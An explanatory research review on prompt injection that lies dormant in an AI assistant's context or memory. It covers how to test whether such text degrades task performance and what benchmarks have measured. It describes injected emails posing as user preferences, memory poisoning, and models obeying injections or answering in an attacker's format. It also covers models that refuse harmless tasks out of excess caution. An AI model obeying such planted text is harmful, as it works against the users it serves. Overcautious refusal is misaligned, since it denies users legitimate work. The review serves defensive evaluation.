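# Does dormant injected text degrade a language model's behaviour? How to test for it, what has been measured, and how to remove it

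## What an assistant reads, and when injected text counts as dormant

A large language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models inside software that assembles this text from the user's question, the conversation so far, and often outside material such as emails, web pages and files. Strangers write some of that material. Prompt injection is text from such an untrusted source that its author wants the model to treat as an instruction.

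Researchers usually measure how often a model carries out an injected instruction, which is called firing. Often the model does not carry it out, but the text stays in the conversation or in the assistant's saved notes while the assistant does other work. Such text is dormant. It might fire later, which is a security problem. It might also make the assistant worse at its ordinary work without ever firing, and judging whether it does requires knowing what the model reads when it produces an answer.

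### The parts of the context

The context window is all the text a model can read when it produces an output. Engineers count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Recent Claude models have a limit of one million tokens, including the answer being written, according to *Context windows* in Anthropic's developer documentation.

A deployed assistant's context usually opens with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Tool descriptions list the functions the model can call, such as a calendar search or a command that sends mail. The context also includes the user's messages, the model's replies, documents the software has retrieved, and tool results, which are the text a tool returns after a call (the full body of an email, for instance). Many assistants also save notes in a memory store outside the conversation, and the software loads some of these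 notes into later sessions.

The user sees little of what the assistant reads. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, with illustrative token counts. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything. These include 4,200 for the system prompt, 2,120 for files of preferences and project conventions, and 680 for the assistant's notes from earlier sessions. The rest are tool names, skill descriptions and details of the machine. The user's first request adds 45 tokens. The assistant then reads four source files totalling 6,900 tokens, and the terminal shows one line for each file.

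An outsider cannot normally write the system prompt or the user's messages. Injected text usually arrives in tool results and retrieved documents, but it can also arrive in tool descriptions from somebody else's server. An attacker needs very little access. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, gives the attacker control of one tool result in one session and nothing afterwards.

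### Why the text has to be in the context

The model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the standard interface to Claude as stateless, so the developer's program continues a conversation by sending the full history with every request. OpenAI likewise calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless". The model has no record of its own to check the history against, and Anthropic allows developers to insert assistant replies that Claude never produced.

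Both companies can also store the history on their own servers, so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier turns still go into the model's input. OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens in such a conversation again, according to company documentation quoted by a participant in *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

Retraining aside, injected text can affect an output only if the text itself, or something derived from it, is in the context for that call. When a conversation nears the context limit, many assistants perform compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary. This removes the malicious email, but the summary may repeat its claim. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its models of that name, describes a Pokémon-playing agent that similarly cleared its history of actions from the context every 100 turns and kept the summaries.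 A model's reasoning can also carry a claim forward, because recent Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the context by default.

Memory systems do the same across sessions. Yang and colleagues inspected the memory store after a session with planted text and sorted what they found into exact copies, paraphrases, and fragments. A search for the email's original wording would find only the exact copies.

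### Three ways to be dormant

In an example from Yang and colleagues, an email contains an instruction, disguised as the user's own preference, to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An assistant might read this email while summarising the inbox, forward nothing, and save the supposed preference to its memory store at the end of the session. From then on, "stored but inactive" could describe the note in three situations, which differ in how the note can affect an answer.

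On Monday the user asks for a train to Lyon. The software searches the memory store, finds nothing about invoices that is relevant to the request, and starts the session without the note. The note is *unloaded*, and it cannot affect the answer directly because no part of it reaches the model. This can be very common. With Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a graph, Yang and colleagues found planted text in the store after 98% of their runs, but in the retrieved material of only a third of later sessions. In one banking run, the system had saved the text word for word but did not include it in the facts it returned for the next query.

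An unloaded note can still do indirect damage by displacing a useful memory. A system that shortlists twenty memories and passes five to the model might give the planted note a shortlist place that a helpful memory would have taken, then discard the note. Yang and colleagues found poorer recall of benign conversation history after poisoning in three of the five memory systems they tested. Displacement would explain this, but so would interference from planted notes that did reach the model, and the recall scores alone are not enough to tell which occurred.

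On Tuesday the user asks which clients have not yet paid. The request uses the word "invoice" repeatedly, so retrieval returns the note, and the model reads it together with the question. The instruction's condition is not met, because nothing is being sent, so the note is loaded but *untriggered*. The log of sent mail is the same as it would be without the note, but the answer may differ, because the model computes every word of it from a context that includes the note. It might list the attacker's address among the clients, or add an irrelevant remark about forwarding. Yang and colleagues tested a similar case by mixing tasks from different domains, such as banking and travel. Even when the planted text was retrieved, the model acted on it less often in tasks outside the domain it targeted. They suggest that the text was less relevant to those tasks.

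On Wednesday the user asks the assistant to send an invoice to a client. The note is in the context and its condition holds, but the assistant sends the invoice only to the client, so the note is *unobeyed*. The model may ignore the note without mentioning it, and its answer could then be as good as ever, or slightly worse in ways that nobody was checking for. It may also refuse openly. Warning the user that someone has planted a false preference is useful, but refusing to send the invoice at all fails the user's task, and a security test that counts only forwarded invoices would record that refusal as a success.

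Yang and colleagues found that planted text stayed dormant in at least three quarters of the later sessions that retrieved it. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with planted text that they had not yet optimised. The model pursued the attacker's objective in 23 to 24% of these sessions under four of the memory systems and in 14% under the fifth, Mem0. The dormant share includes both sessions where nothing triggered the text and sessions where the model did not obey it. It also counts retrieved fragments, some of which may no longer have contained a complete instruction.

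Whether a text is dormant depends on the particular call, since the same note can be left out of the context on Monday and loaded but not obeyed on Wednesday. If the assistant asks on Wednesday whether it should forward the invoice "as usual", it has sent nothing, but the note has plainly shaped the reply. A tester has to decide beforehand whether that counts as firing or as damage from dormant text. Once a note has fired, later sessions are also harder to interpret. An assistant that has forwarded one invoice may save a record of having done so, and later sessions then contain the original note plus an apparent precedent.

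### What damage to look for

The obvious harm is a wrong answer, such as a list of clients that includes the attacker's address. It is harder to notice when the assistant neglects its other instructions. For example, if the operator's system prompt requires a reference number in every reply, the assistant may start to leave it out once the injected instructions compete with the prompt. The assistant may also become too cautious, and add a warning about suspicious emails to an answer about trains or refuse a harmless request. The tone of its answers may drift towards that of the injected text and become more urgent or more commercial.

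These are possibilities until someone measures them, except for the extra cost, which arises because the model is stateless and the note has to be sent again with every call. A 200-token note that stays in the context for fifty more calls adds 10,000 input tokens. Caching, where the provider reuses its processing of an unchanged opening stretch of the context, lowers the price of those tokens, but Anthropic points out that they still occupy the window. This brings the next compaction nearer. If the model reasons about whether to trust the note, the developer pays for that reasoning too.

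Models fail in different ways, which affects what a tester should count. *Context Rot* (2025), by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested models on inputs much longer than an invoice email. When the context contained misleading passages, Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Counting only wrong answers would miss the abstentions, which are also failures for a user who needed the answer.

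### Pollution, poisoning and rot

Developers have a loose vocabulary for contexts that have gone bad, and the main terms were all in circulation by the autumn of 2025.

The term "context poisoning" comes from Google's account of an agent playing Pokémon. In *Gemini 2.5*, Comanici, Doi and colleagues use it for a state in which misinformation about the game had entered many parts of the agent's context, including its goals and summaries. The model had produced the errors itself, without an attacker, and they could take a very long time to undo. One resulting strategy was to let every Pokémon in the party faint so that the game would transport the player out of a place the agent could simply have left. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (Breunig, 2025) passed the term on to other developers on 17 June, and *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (Breunig,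 2025) defined it a few days later as a hallucination or other error that enters the context and that the model then refers to repeatedly. Security researchers use "poisoning" for a deliberate act, as Yang and colleagues do when they describe memory poisoning by an attacker.

Willison (2025) credited a Hacker News user called Workaccount2 with coining "context rot" when he reposted the user's comment on his weblog on 18 June. The commenter described contexts that grow "with lots of distractions and dead ends" and wanted a way to prune "poisonous tokens", so the complaint was about content at least as much as length. A month later, Chroma used the phrase as the title of its report, which focused on length and tested how reliability falls as input grows. Anthropic's September 2025 article *Effective context engineering for AI agents* also ties the term to length, defining context rot as the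 decline in a model's ability to recall information from its context as the number of tokens rises.

The same article warns of "context pollution" but never defines it. Judging by the remedies Anthropic proposes, such as clearing old tool results, the term means low-value material that uses up the model's "attention budget".

Writers don't use these terms consistently. Breunig discusses one experiment under the heading "context clash" but explains its result as "context confusion". He uses "context distraction" for when a context grows so long that the model relies on it too heavily, while Chroma uses "distractor" for a passage that is on the right topic but does not answer the question. A developer who complains of a "poisoned" context may mean either an attack or a hallucination.

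## Designing a test that isolates the effect of dormant text

Running the same train bookings with and without the invoice note would show whether the note makes an assistant worse at booking trains, but not why. The note makes the context longer, adds an instruction that competes with the user's request, and may look suspicious enough to make the model cautious. A tester needs two more versions of every task to tell these possible causes apart.

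### The four conditions

In the clean condition, the tester adds nothing. The filler control adds harmless text with no instruction, such as a paragraph about an office move. A third condition adds a harmless instruction unrelated to the task, such as to prefer window tables when booking restaurants. The last condition adds the dormant injection.

The three added texts should have the same number of tokens, counted with the tested model's own tokenizer, and sit at the same point in the same tool result or memory note. The model version, tools, sampling settings and system prompt should stay the same across conditions. The system prompt can matter a great deal. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that converts untrusted text into images. With the default system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 did not act on any injection, but in the logs it often put off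 financial tasks whose details were incomplete. The researchers switched to a prompt telling the model that it had enough information to act. A tester who made that switch in only one condition would mistake its effect for an effect of the injection.

The added text also has to reach the model. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts. Each task comes with the list of tool calls that solves it, so a tester can plant text in a result the assistant will need to read. For a memory store, the tester has to log the assembled context and check that retrieval returned the note. If it didn't, the run tested unloaded text and has to be counted separately.

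Suppose task success is 80% in the clean condition, 79% with filler, 78% with the harmless instruction and 74% with the injection. These figures are invented to illustrate what each comparison measures.

| Comparison | Points lost | What the loss reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and filler | 1 | Extra text at that position |
| Filler and harmless instruction | 1 | An instruction being there, whatever it asks for |
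| Harmless instruction and injection | 4 | The injection's own content, including runs in which it fired |
| Clean and injection | 6 | The whole loss to the user |

The third comparison works only if the attacker's purpose is almost the only difference between the two instructions. When the user asks about unpaid invoices, an invoice injection is on topic and a restaurant preference isn't, so the topic alone could explain a difference in scores. The tester can avoid this by choosing tasks unrelated to both instructions, or by writing a harmless instruction about invoices.

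### Repeating the runs

An assistant can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next even when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran programming agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature (which controls random sampling) to zero didn't remove the variation. Two attempts at a task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

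The hypothetical 6-point loss above is as large as the widest of those gaps, so one clean run and one injected run of the whole test would be weak evidence. A few repeats may not be enough either. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared AI coding agents and found that the weaker of two agent-and-model pairings came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the possible draws of three runs each.

Repeating each task makes its score more precise but doesn't add tasks. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited repeats, because a different set of questions would have given a different result. Injection benchmarks pair each user task with several attacker goals, and these pairs are easy to mistake for separate tasks.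 The AgentDojo part of Zhang and colleagues' main test has 130 pairs but only 20 distinct user tasks, so one unusual task can move the total noticeably.

### What to score

Measuring task success requires a check that the injected text can't influence. In AgentDojo, a program inspects the assistant's answer and the state of the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that took over the assistant might take over the judge too.

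Firing, where the assistant obeys the injected text, needs a separate score from task completion, since an assistant can send the invoice correctly and also forward it to the attacker. Instruction adherence also needs its own score. If the system prompt requires a reference number in every reply, a program can check every run for the number, including runs that completed the task.

Refusals are harder to count. A reply that warns the user about the note and then books the train is a success with a warning. A request that never reached the model isn't a refusal. When Zhang and colleagues tried their defence with speech, the provider's interface rejected all 56 text inputs built on one attack template before the model processed them. In another of their tests, Kimi K2.6 returned 78 empty replies with no logged error. A script that treated every missing answer as a refusal would have counted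 both sets of results as caution by the model.

To measure resource use, the tester should record input tokens, output tokens (including reasoning) and the number of tool calls. The note itself adds input tokens, and the comparison with filler shows whether the model also reasons longer or takes extra steps.

Four scores, each tested on three neighbouring comparisons, give twelve statistical tests. If the tests were independent and the text had no effect, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one result being significant at the 5% level. The tester should therefore name one main comparison before seeing any results. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, applies significance tests only to pooled results for each type of measurement. For a single subject area, it reports an interval without a test and labels anything under 25 pairs "insufficient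 sample".

### What task success under attack includes

Many security papers report how often an assistant completes the user's task when an injection is present. This rate averages runs in which the assistant followed the injection with runs in which the injection only interfered with the task, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dormant text.

Papers also define utility under attack differently. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues) defines it as the share of cases in which the assistant solves the user's task "without any adversarial side effects", so an assistant that pays the right bill but also sends the attacker money fails. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages answer quality over all contaminated inputs, where quality can mean accuracy or, for open questions, overlap with a reference answer. It scores each answer against the user's task alone and measures the attacker's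 task separately, through the attack success rate. In the document-reading test by Zhang and colleagues, a run can count as both a completed task and a successful attack. The same runs could therefore give a lower figure under the *AgentDojo* definition than under the other two.

These figures, together with the clean baseline and the attack success rate, can give a minimum for the harm that came from runs in which the injection didn't fire, but they don't give the exact amount.

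### A minimum for the loss without firing

Take 100 clean runs and 100 runs of the same tasks with the injection. The assistant completes 80 of the clean runs and 74 of the others, a net loss of six. The injection fired in four runs. Even if all four failed, and all four would have succeeded without the injection, firing accounts for only four of the lost successes. The other two must come from runs in which it did not fire. In general:

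loss without firing ≥ clean baseline − task success with the injection − attack success rate

Here that is 80 − 74 − 4 = 2 points. The true figure may be higher. If all four fired runs also completed the user's task, the entire six-point loss comes from the other runs. The AgentDojo definition counts every fired run as a failure, so firing removes exactly as many successes as those runs would have had without it. If the injection fired on tasks of average difficulty, that would be 80% of four, or 3.2 points, which leaves 2.8 for interference.

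The result depends on how the tester counted firing. Zhang and colleagues try seven attack templates on each pair and report the share of pairs in which at least one succeeds. This is higher than the share of individual runs in which the injection fired, so subtracting it gives a minimum that is still valid but too low, and often below zero. Defining firing too strictly makes the minimum too high. If the assistant tries to send money to the attacker but gets the account number wrong, AgentDojo's check records no successful attack, and any damage in that run would be wrongly attributed to dormant text. When Zhang and colleagues also counted such attempts, the attack success rate for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rose from 90.0% to 95.4%. The formula needs the share of individual runs in which the injection fired under this broader definition.

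The clean and injected runs must also contain the same mix of tasks, but the published AgentDojo averages use different mixes. Banking accounts for 16 of the 97 tasks in the clean baseline (16%). The benchmark pairs each banking task with nine attacker goals, so these tasks make up 144 of the 629 attacked cases (23%). If banking tasks are unusually hard, task success will look lower under attack even when the injections have no effect. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their attack-free runs by removing the injection but repeating each task as often as it appeared in the attacked set.

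The two points may also have nothing to do with the attacker. The minimum drops to one point if the baseline is the filler control's 79% instead of the clean 80%, and to zero if it is the harmless instruction's 78%. In this example, firing could explain the entire 4-point gap between the harmless instruction and the injection, and the rest of the loss could come from having any extra instruction in the context.

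### Why discarding the fired runs gives the wrong answer

Discarding the runs in which the injection fired and comparing the rest with the clean baseline gives a biased result. Injections fire more on some tasks than on others, so the remaining runs no longer represent the original set.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against injection, groups tasks by how much the user leaves for the assistant to decide. In banking, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases in the most open group, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% in the group where the user had specified everything. The groups are small, but the order was generally the same across the other accounts and defences.

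Suppose that, without an injection, an assistant completes 60% of 50 open-ended tasks and all of 50 specified tasks, for a baseline success rate of 80%. Now add an injection that fires in 20 of the open-ended runs and has no effect on the other runs. Discarding the fired runs leaves 30 open-ended runs with 18 successes and 50 specified runs with 50 successes. The success rate is then 68 out of 80, or 85%, so the injection appears to have raised it by five percentage points.

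If it had fired in 20 of the easy runs instead, the remaining success rate would be 60 out of 80, or 75%, and a harmless text would appear to lower success by five points. The size and direction of the error depend on which tasks the tester discards.

One remedy is to compare task by task. For each task, the tester subtracts the clean success rate from the success rate in runs where the injection didn't fire, then averages the differences with equal weight. In the example this gives zero, which is correct. The method requires repeated runs of each task, and it can't measure the effect on a task where the injection fired every time.

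Comparing runs within a task can still leave some bias. The injection can't fire in a run that crashes before the assistant opens the malicious email, so early failures are overrepresented among the runs where it didn't fire. Clean runs crash early too, but the clean group still includes all its successful runs.

It is safer to use an injection whose trigger cannot occur in the test. For example, the injected note could concern outgoing invoices while every task is about trains or calendars and the model has no tool for sending mail. The tester then has no triggered runs to discard and can compare all the runs with the note to all the runs without it. The logs are still worth checking for attempts to follow the note.

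This design measures only the effect of untriggered text. For unobeyed text, where the model must decide whether to follow the note, the tester has to fall back on the task-by-task comparison and the minimum from the previous section.

### How many tasks the test needs

With one clean and one injected run of each task, the results form pairs. In most pairs both runs pass or both fail, and these say nothing about which condition is better. The evidence lies in the pairs that disagree. McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for comparing classifiers on paired data, uses only those. If b tasks pass only in the clean condition and c tasks pass only with the injection, the test statistic is

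(b − c)² / (b + c)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level when this exceeds 3.84.

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool, gives a formula from Connor (1987) for the number of pairs this requires. With p for the share of pairs that disagree and d for the drop in task success, it is

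n = [1.96 √p + 0.84 √(p − d²)]² / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power.

Suppose 10% of pairs disagree and the injection lowers success by two points. Then 6% of tasks pass only when clean and 4% pass only with the injection. The first term in the brackets is 1.96 × 0.3162 = 0.620 and the second is 0.84 × 0.3156 = 0.265. The square of their sum is 0.783, and dividing by 0.0004 gives about 1,960 tasks. With that many tasks, we would expect about 118 losses and 78 gains, which gives a test statistic of about 7.8. The expected value has to be well above the 3.84 threshold because chance will lower the statistic in some experiments.

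For a five-point drop, d² is 0.0025 and the answer is about 310 tasks. The table gives rounded results for other rates of disagreement.

| Pairs that disagree | Tasks to detect a 2-point drop | Tasks to detect a 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 | 310 |
| 15% | 2,940 | 470 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 630 |

Ten percent may be too low for assistants that work in many steps. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so the outcome varied on about 37% of tasks. Two runs of that agent with no injection would therefore disagree on roughly 15 to 22% of tasks. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of video question-answering methods, points out that the disagreement rate also depends on which conditions the tester compares. A small pilot that runs the clean condition twice would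 give a usable floor for it.

Repeating each task can reduce the number of tasks needed by averaging out this randomness. Each task then has a success rate in each condition instead of a single pass or fail, and the tester should compare those rates across tasks with a paired test. Entering ten repeats of 100 tasks into McNemar's test as 1,000 independent pairs would make the result look far more certain than it is.

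A small study that reports "no effect" may have missed a real one. With 100 tasks and 10% disagreement, the test would detect a real two-point drop only about one time in ten, and a five-point drop about one time in three. To reach 80% power, the drop would have to be nearly nine points, which requires almost every disagreement to go the same way. *Qistas* calculates that with nine disagreeing pairs, an exact version of McNemar's test has 80% power only if the true split is at least 91 to 9. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the commonly used exact conditional version has considerably less power than the ordinary test or the mid-p variant, so a small study can lose some sensitivity just by using it.

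Suppose such a study finds five tasks that pass only without the injection and five that pass only with it. The measured difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly a six-point loss to a six-point gain. That range includes the effect of the invented injection in the first table. To support a claim of no meaningful harm, researchers should state the largest acceptable loss and show that the interval excludes it. If that limit is two points and the two conditions disagree on 10% of tasks, this takes more than 960 tasks, even when the measured difference is zero.

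A test with enough data can detect effects of a point or two. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looked for biases that language models don't mention in their reasoning, used McNemar's test on 766 to 2,500 pairs. The smallest effects it detected were 1.5 to 2.2 points, and they came from the larger samples or from less strict corrections for multiple testing.

Caution is also needed when a small study does find harm. Card and colleagues explain that significant results from underpowered experiments tend to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes get its direction wrong. With 100 tasks and 10% disagreement, a measured drop generally has to exceed six points to be significant, so if the true loss is two points, any significant drop will be at least three times the true loss.

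## What unobeyed injections cost on a single task

Security papers often report each model's task-success score with and without an injection. Where the model almost never obeyed the injection, the gap between the two scores is the closest available measurement of the harm done by unobeyed text. However, the researchers below did not run controls with filler text or a harmless instruction, so a gap may come from the extra text, or from an extra instruction of any kind, rather than from the attacker's content.

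In the most informative of these tests, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about seven to ten points on tasks that took several steps with tools, but almost nothing on questions about a single document.

### Early tests with a second question

In *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested eight models on 1,000 questions from each of four standard question-answering datasets. They gave the models each question with a passage presented as a web search result. At the end of the passage they added a second, harmless question, which the passage also answered. They used the system prompt to tell the models to ignore any instructions inside the search results.

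Their main measure was the performance drop rate, the proportion of the original accuracy that disappears when the injection is present:

performance drop rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy with the injection) / clean accuracy

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the rate is 25%. A model could lose those 20 points by answering the injected question or by answering the user's question poorly. To tell which question a model was answering, Li and colleagues also scored each reply against the injected question's answer. Suppose 15% of replies in this example match it. Firing then accounts for at most 15 of the 20 lost points, and interference for at least five. That minimum would be too high if the model sometimes answered the injected question incorrectly.

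GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 were much more robust than the six open models. Following instructions well did not protect a model. Zephyr-7B scored highest of the small models on a general test of instruction following, but it was the least robust of all eight. Li and colleagues concluded that some models would follow any instruction in the prompt and paid most attention to the end of the prompt. For those models, much of the drop probably came from obeying the injected instructions, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of text that a model reads and ignores.

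### Frontier models in simulated accounts

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, puts the injection in a tool result that the assistant reads while working in a simulated account. Each test runs in one session, though MemoryDojo later built multi-session tasks from the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on their 130 AgentDojo pairs with seven attack templates each, for a total of 910 attacked runs per model. Three models almost never obeyed the injections. The last column gives the minimum loss in task success from injections the model did not obey, calculated as the drop in task success minus the attack success rate.

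| Model | Clean task success (%) | With injection (%) | Attack success (%) | Minimum loss without firing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.5 | 90.4 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.8 | 70.5 | 1.5 | 8.8 |

This calculation requires both task-success scores to cover the same mix of tasks, and they appear to. The clean runs followed the schedule of the 130 pairs. Zhang and colleagues do not state how they averaged task success under attack, but their score of 90.4% matches 823 of 910 runs and does not match any whole number of pairs out of 130. Every pair went through all seven templates, so averaging over the 910 runs leaves the mix of tasks unchanged.

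The attack success rate counts pairs on which at least one template worked, not successful runs. GPT-5.5 had one such pair, so between one and seven of its 910 runs could have been successful attacks. Its minimum loss is therefore between 6.5 and 7.2 points. Haiku 4.5 had two such pairs, and its minimum loss is between 8.8 and 10.1 points.

Opus 4.7 is the simplest case because it never obeyed an injection. It failed 87 of the 910 runs with injected text, whereas it would have failed about 14 at its failure rate on clean runs.

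For the other seven models, the minimum is below zero because they obeyed injections too often for the subtraction to be informative. Kimi K2.6's results show why obeying an injection and failing the task need separate scores. At least one template succeeded on 50.8% of the model's pairs, but task success only fell from 84.8% to 84.7%.

Because the 910 runs cover only 20 distinct user tasks, the losses in the table could come mostly from a single task. If the test used all nine of AgentDojo's banking goals with each banking task, one task would account for 63 of the attacked runs. GPT-5.5 failed 66 runs in total, so one banking task that it could never complete with an injection present would explain nearly the whole loss. A single template could also be the cause, since failing half of one template's runs would account for a loss of 7.1 points. The averages fit either explanation, as well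 as a small loss spread across all tasks and templates.

A score based on only 20 tasks can be unstable. Haiku 4.5 scored 80.8% in the clean text runs and 87.7% in a second set of clean runs that presented the same tool results as images. The difference is nine runs out of 130, exactly the number that one banking task with nine goals would contribute. Zhang and colleagues describe a banking task in which the user asked for total spending in March 2022. In the text run they inspected, Haiku wrongly included a £10 payment that the user had received. In the image run, it left the payment out and gave the right total. Haiku's 10-point loss under attack is therefore weaker evidence than the losses of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, whose clean scores were the same in both formats.

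### The same models reading one document

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on a much simpler task. The user supplied an article, a code snippet, a CV or an email, and asked for a short summary and answers to three factual questions. An injection in the middle of the document told the model to call an unrelated tool, such as one that books a flight or deletes a file. Without the injection, all ten models scored 100%.

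With the injection present, GPT-5.5 still scored 100% and never obeyed it. Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 99.5%, failing two of 392 runs. Opus obeyed at least one template on 5.4% of the pairs and Haiku on 17.9%, so those failures may have come from runs where the model obeyed the injection. Unobeyed injections did not measurably impair these three models' reading of a short document.

The questions were easy and there were only four documents, so a harder reading test might show a loss. A possible reason for the different result on AgentDojo is that its tasks can require several more tool calls after the assistant has read the injection. The text stays in the context for all of them, so it has more chances to interfere. Nobody has tested this explanation.

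### Injections that dictate the form of the reply

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower on the same documents, at 87.0%. Zhang and colleagues read its logs and found that the failures were concentrated in two of the seven templates, both of which required a particular reply format. Some of the failed replies were empty. Others contained part of a JSON object (a common format for structured data) or an answer in the attacker's format.

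The model scored 87.0% over 392 runs, which means it failed 51. Zhang and colleagues counted 51 failures under those two templates, so the other five seem to have caused none. The model failed nearly half of its runs with the two templates, which can't be seen from the average over all seven.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a poor example of a model ignoring an injection, however, because at least one template succeeded on 98.2% of its document pairs. A model that answers in the attacker's format also obeys the injection in a way, even if it never calls the attacker's tool. The empty replies are harder to classify, because a model that calls a tool often writes no text in the same step. Kimi K2.6's 78 empty replies were concentrated in the same two templates, and some may also have accompanied a successful attack.

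A tester who scores only whether the model took the harmful action will classify the injection as unobeyed in many of these runs. If the tester also records whether the reply took the form the injection demanded, they can measure how much of the loss comes from this partial obedience.

### Showing the injection as an image

The image runs tested a defence that Zhang and colleagues call Pictionary. It gives the model every tool result as a picture of black text on a white page, while the system prompt and the user's request remain ordinary text. Models learn to follow instructions mostly from text, so a model should be able to read the words in the picture without treating them as commands. In a preliminary test with two conflicting harmless instructions, six models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the one in text as the one in an image.

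The defence lowered attack success on AgentDojo for every model that had ever obeyed an injection. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 83.1% to 41.5%. Zhang and colleagues then collected stronger attacks on banking tasks, using automated searches and 144 hours of human expert work. Against these attacks, the defence cut the success rate for Haiku 4.5 from 97.6% to 9.5%, but it barely protected Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, where attacks still succeeded 97.8% of the time.

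The injected words stay in the context, where the model can still read them, so the defence turns some obeyed injections into unobeyed ones. The task scores show whether the assistant's ordinary work recovers. Gemini 3.1 Pro partly recovered, with task success under attack rising from 77.7% to 87.4%, compared with 100% without an injection. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did not improve. Attack success was zero for both, but they scored 8.3 and 7.4 points below their clean results, almost the same gaps as with text. GPT-5.4 nano also stopped obeying completely but still scored 7.6 points below its clean score with images.

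Haiku 4.5 had the largest loss of the models that rarely obeyed, falling from 87.7% to 62.2% with attack success at only 0.8%. Part of that loss may come from rejected images rather than from how the model handles injected text, because Anthropic's interface rejected images more than 8,000 pixels tall and an injection makes the page taller. In a separate test with long tool results and injections, Haiku completed 14% of runs when each result was one tall image and 99% when the software split it into pages.

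Using images also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. The success rate on 100 programming tasks fell from 66% to 57% for Haiku 4.5 and from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini, while Kimi K2.6 stayed at 65%. An edit to a program fails if the model misreads even one character of the line being replaced. Usage fees rose by roughly 26 to 55%, depending on the model and the type of task.

### Agents working in a terminal

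Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models as agents that work by typing commands. The 40 tasks, all run in isolated containers, included fixing bugs, organising files and setting up software. The researchers wrote 56 attacks and planted them in places such as files, file names and program output. They scored every run twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge reading the log and once with programs that checked the final state of the container.

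Two models had attack success rates below 9% on both measures and no known problem with their runs. The results for Haiku 4.5 depend heavily on which scores one uses.

| Model | Scored by | Clean task success (%) | With injection (%) | Attack success (%) | Loss minus attack success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judge | 75.0 | 52.6 | 8.4 | 14.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Programs | 52.5 | 43.3 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
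| GPT-5 Nano | Judge | 65.0 | 63.3 | 8.4 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Programs | 21.2 | 28.9 | 5.6 | −13.3 |

The judge's results imply that Haiku lost at least 14 points for reasons other than firing, but the programs' results would allow firing to explain nearly all of the loss. The 14-point minimum would also shrink if the judge had missed successful attacks. In a comparison with human annotators, the judge failed to flag 24 of the 60 runs that people had labelled as obeying the injection. If it missed the same proportion everywhere, Haiku's true attack success rate would be 14% and the minimum would fall to 8.4 points. This adjustment is probably too large, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately filled part of the sample with runs on which several judges disagreed.

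GPT-5 Nano's task success rose by almost eight points on the programs' score when injections were present. This is more likely to reflect noise in the clean score than a real improvement. Nguyen and colleagues ran each of the 40 tasks only once without an injection, so a single changed outcome moves the clean score by 2.5 points. They also ran each attack only on tasks that had a suitable place for it, so the clean and attacked scores weight the tasks differently. The last column is therefore a rough estimate, not a strict minimum.

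A spending limit cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs short, so its 20-point loss on the judge's score, with an attack success rate of only 3.2%, may not reflect the effect of unobeyed injections. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading that low rate as robustness. GPT-5 obeyed the injection in 26.3% of attacked runs, yet its task success was 94.3%, slightly above the 92.5% in clean runs. It often treated the injected instruction as a step the task required, and carried out both the instruction and the task.

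### Partial obedience

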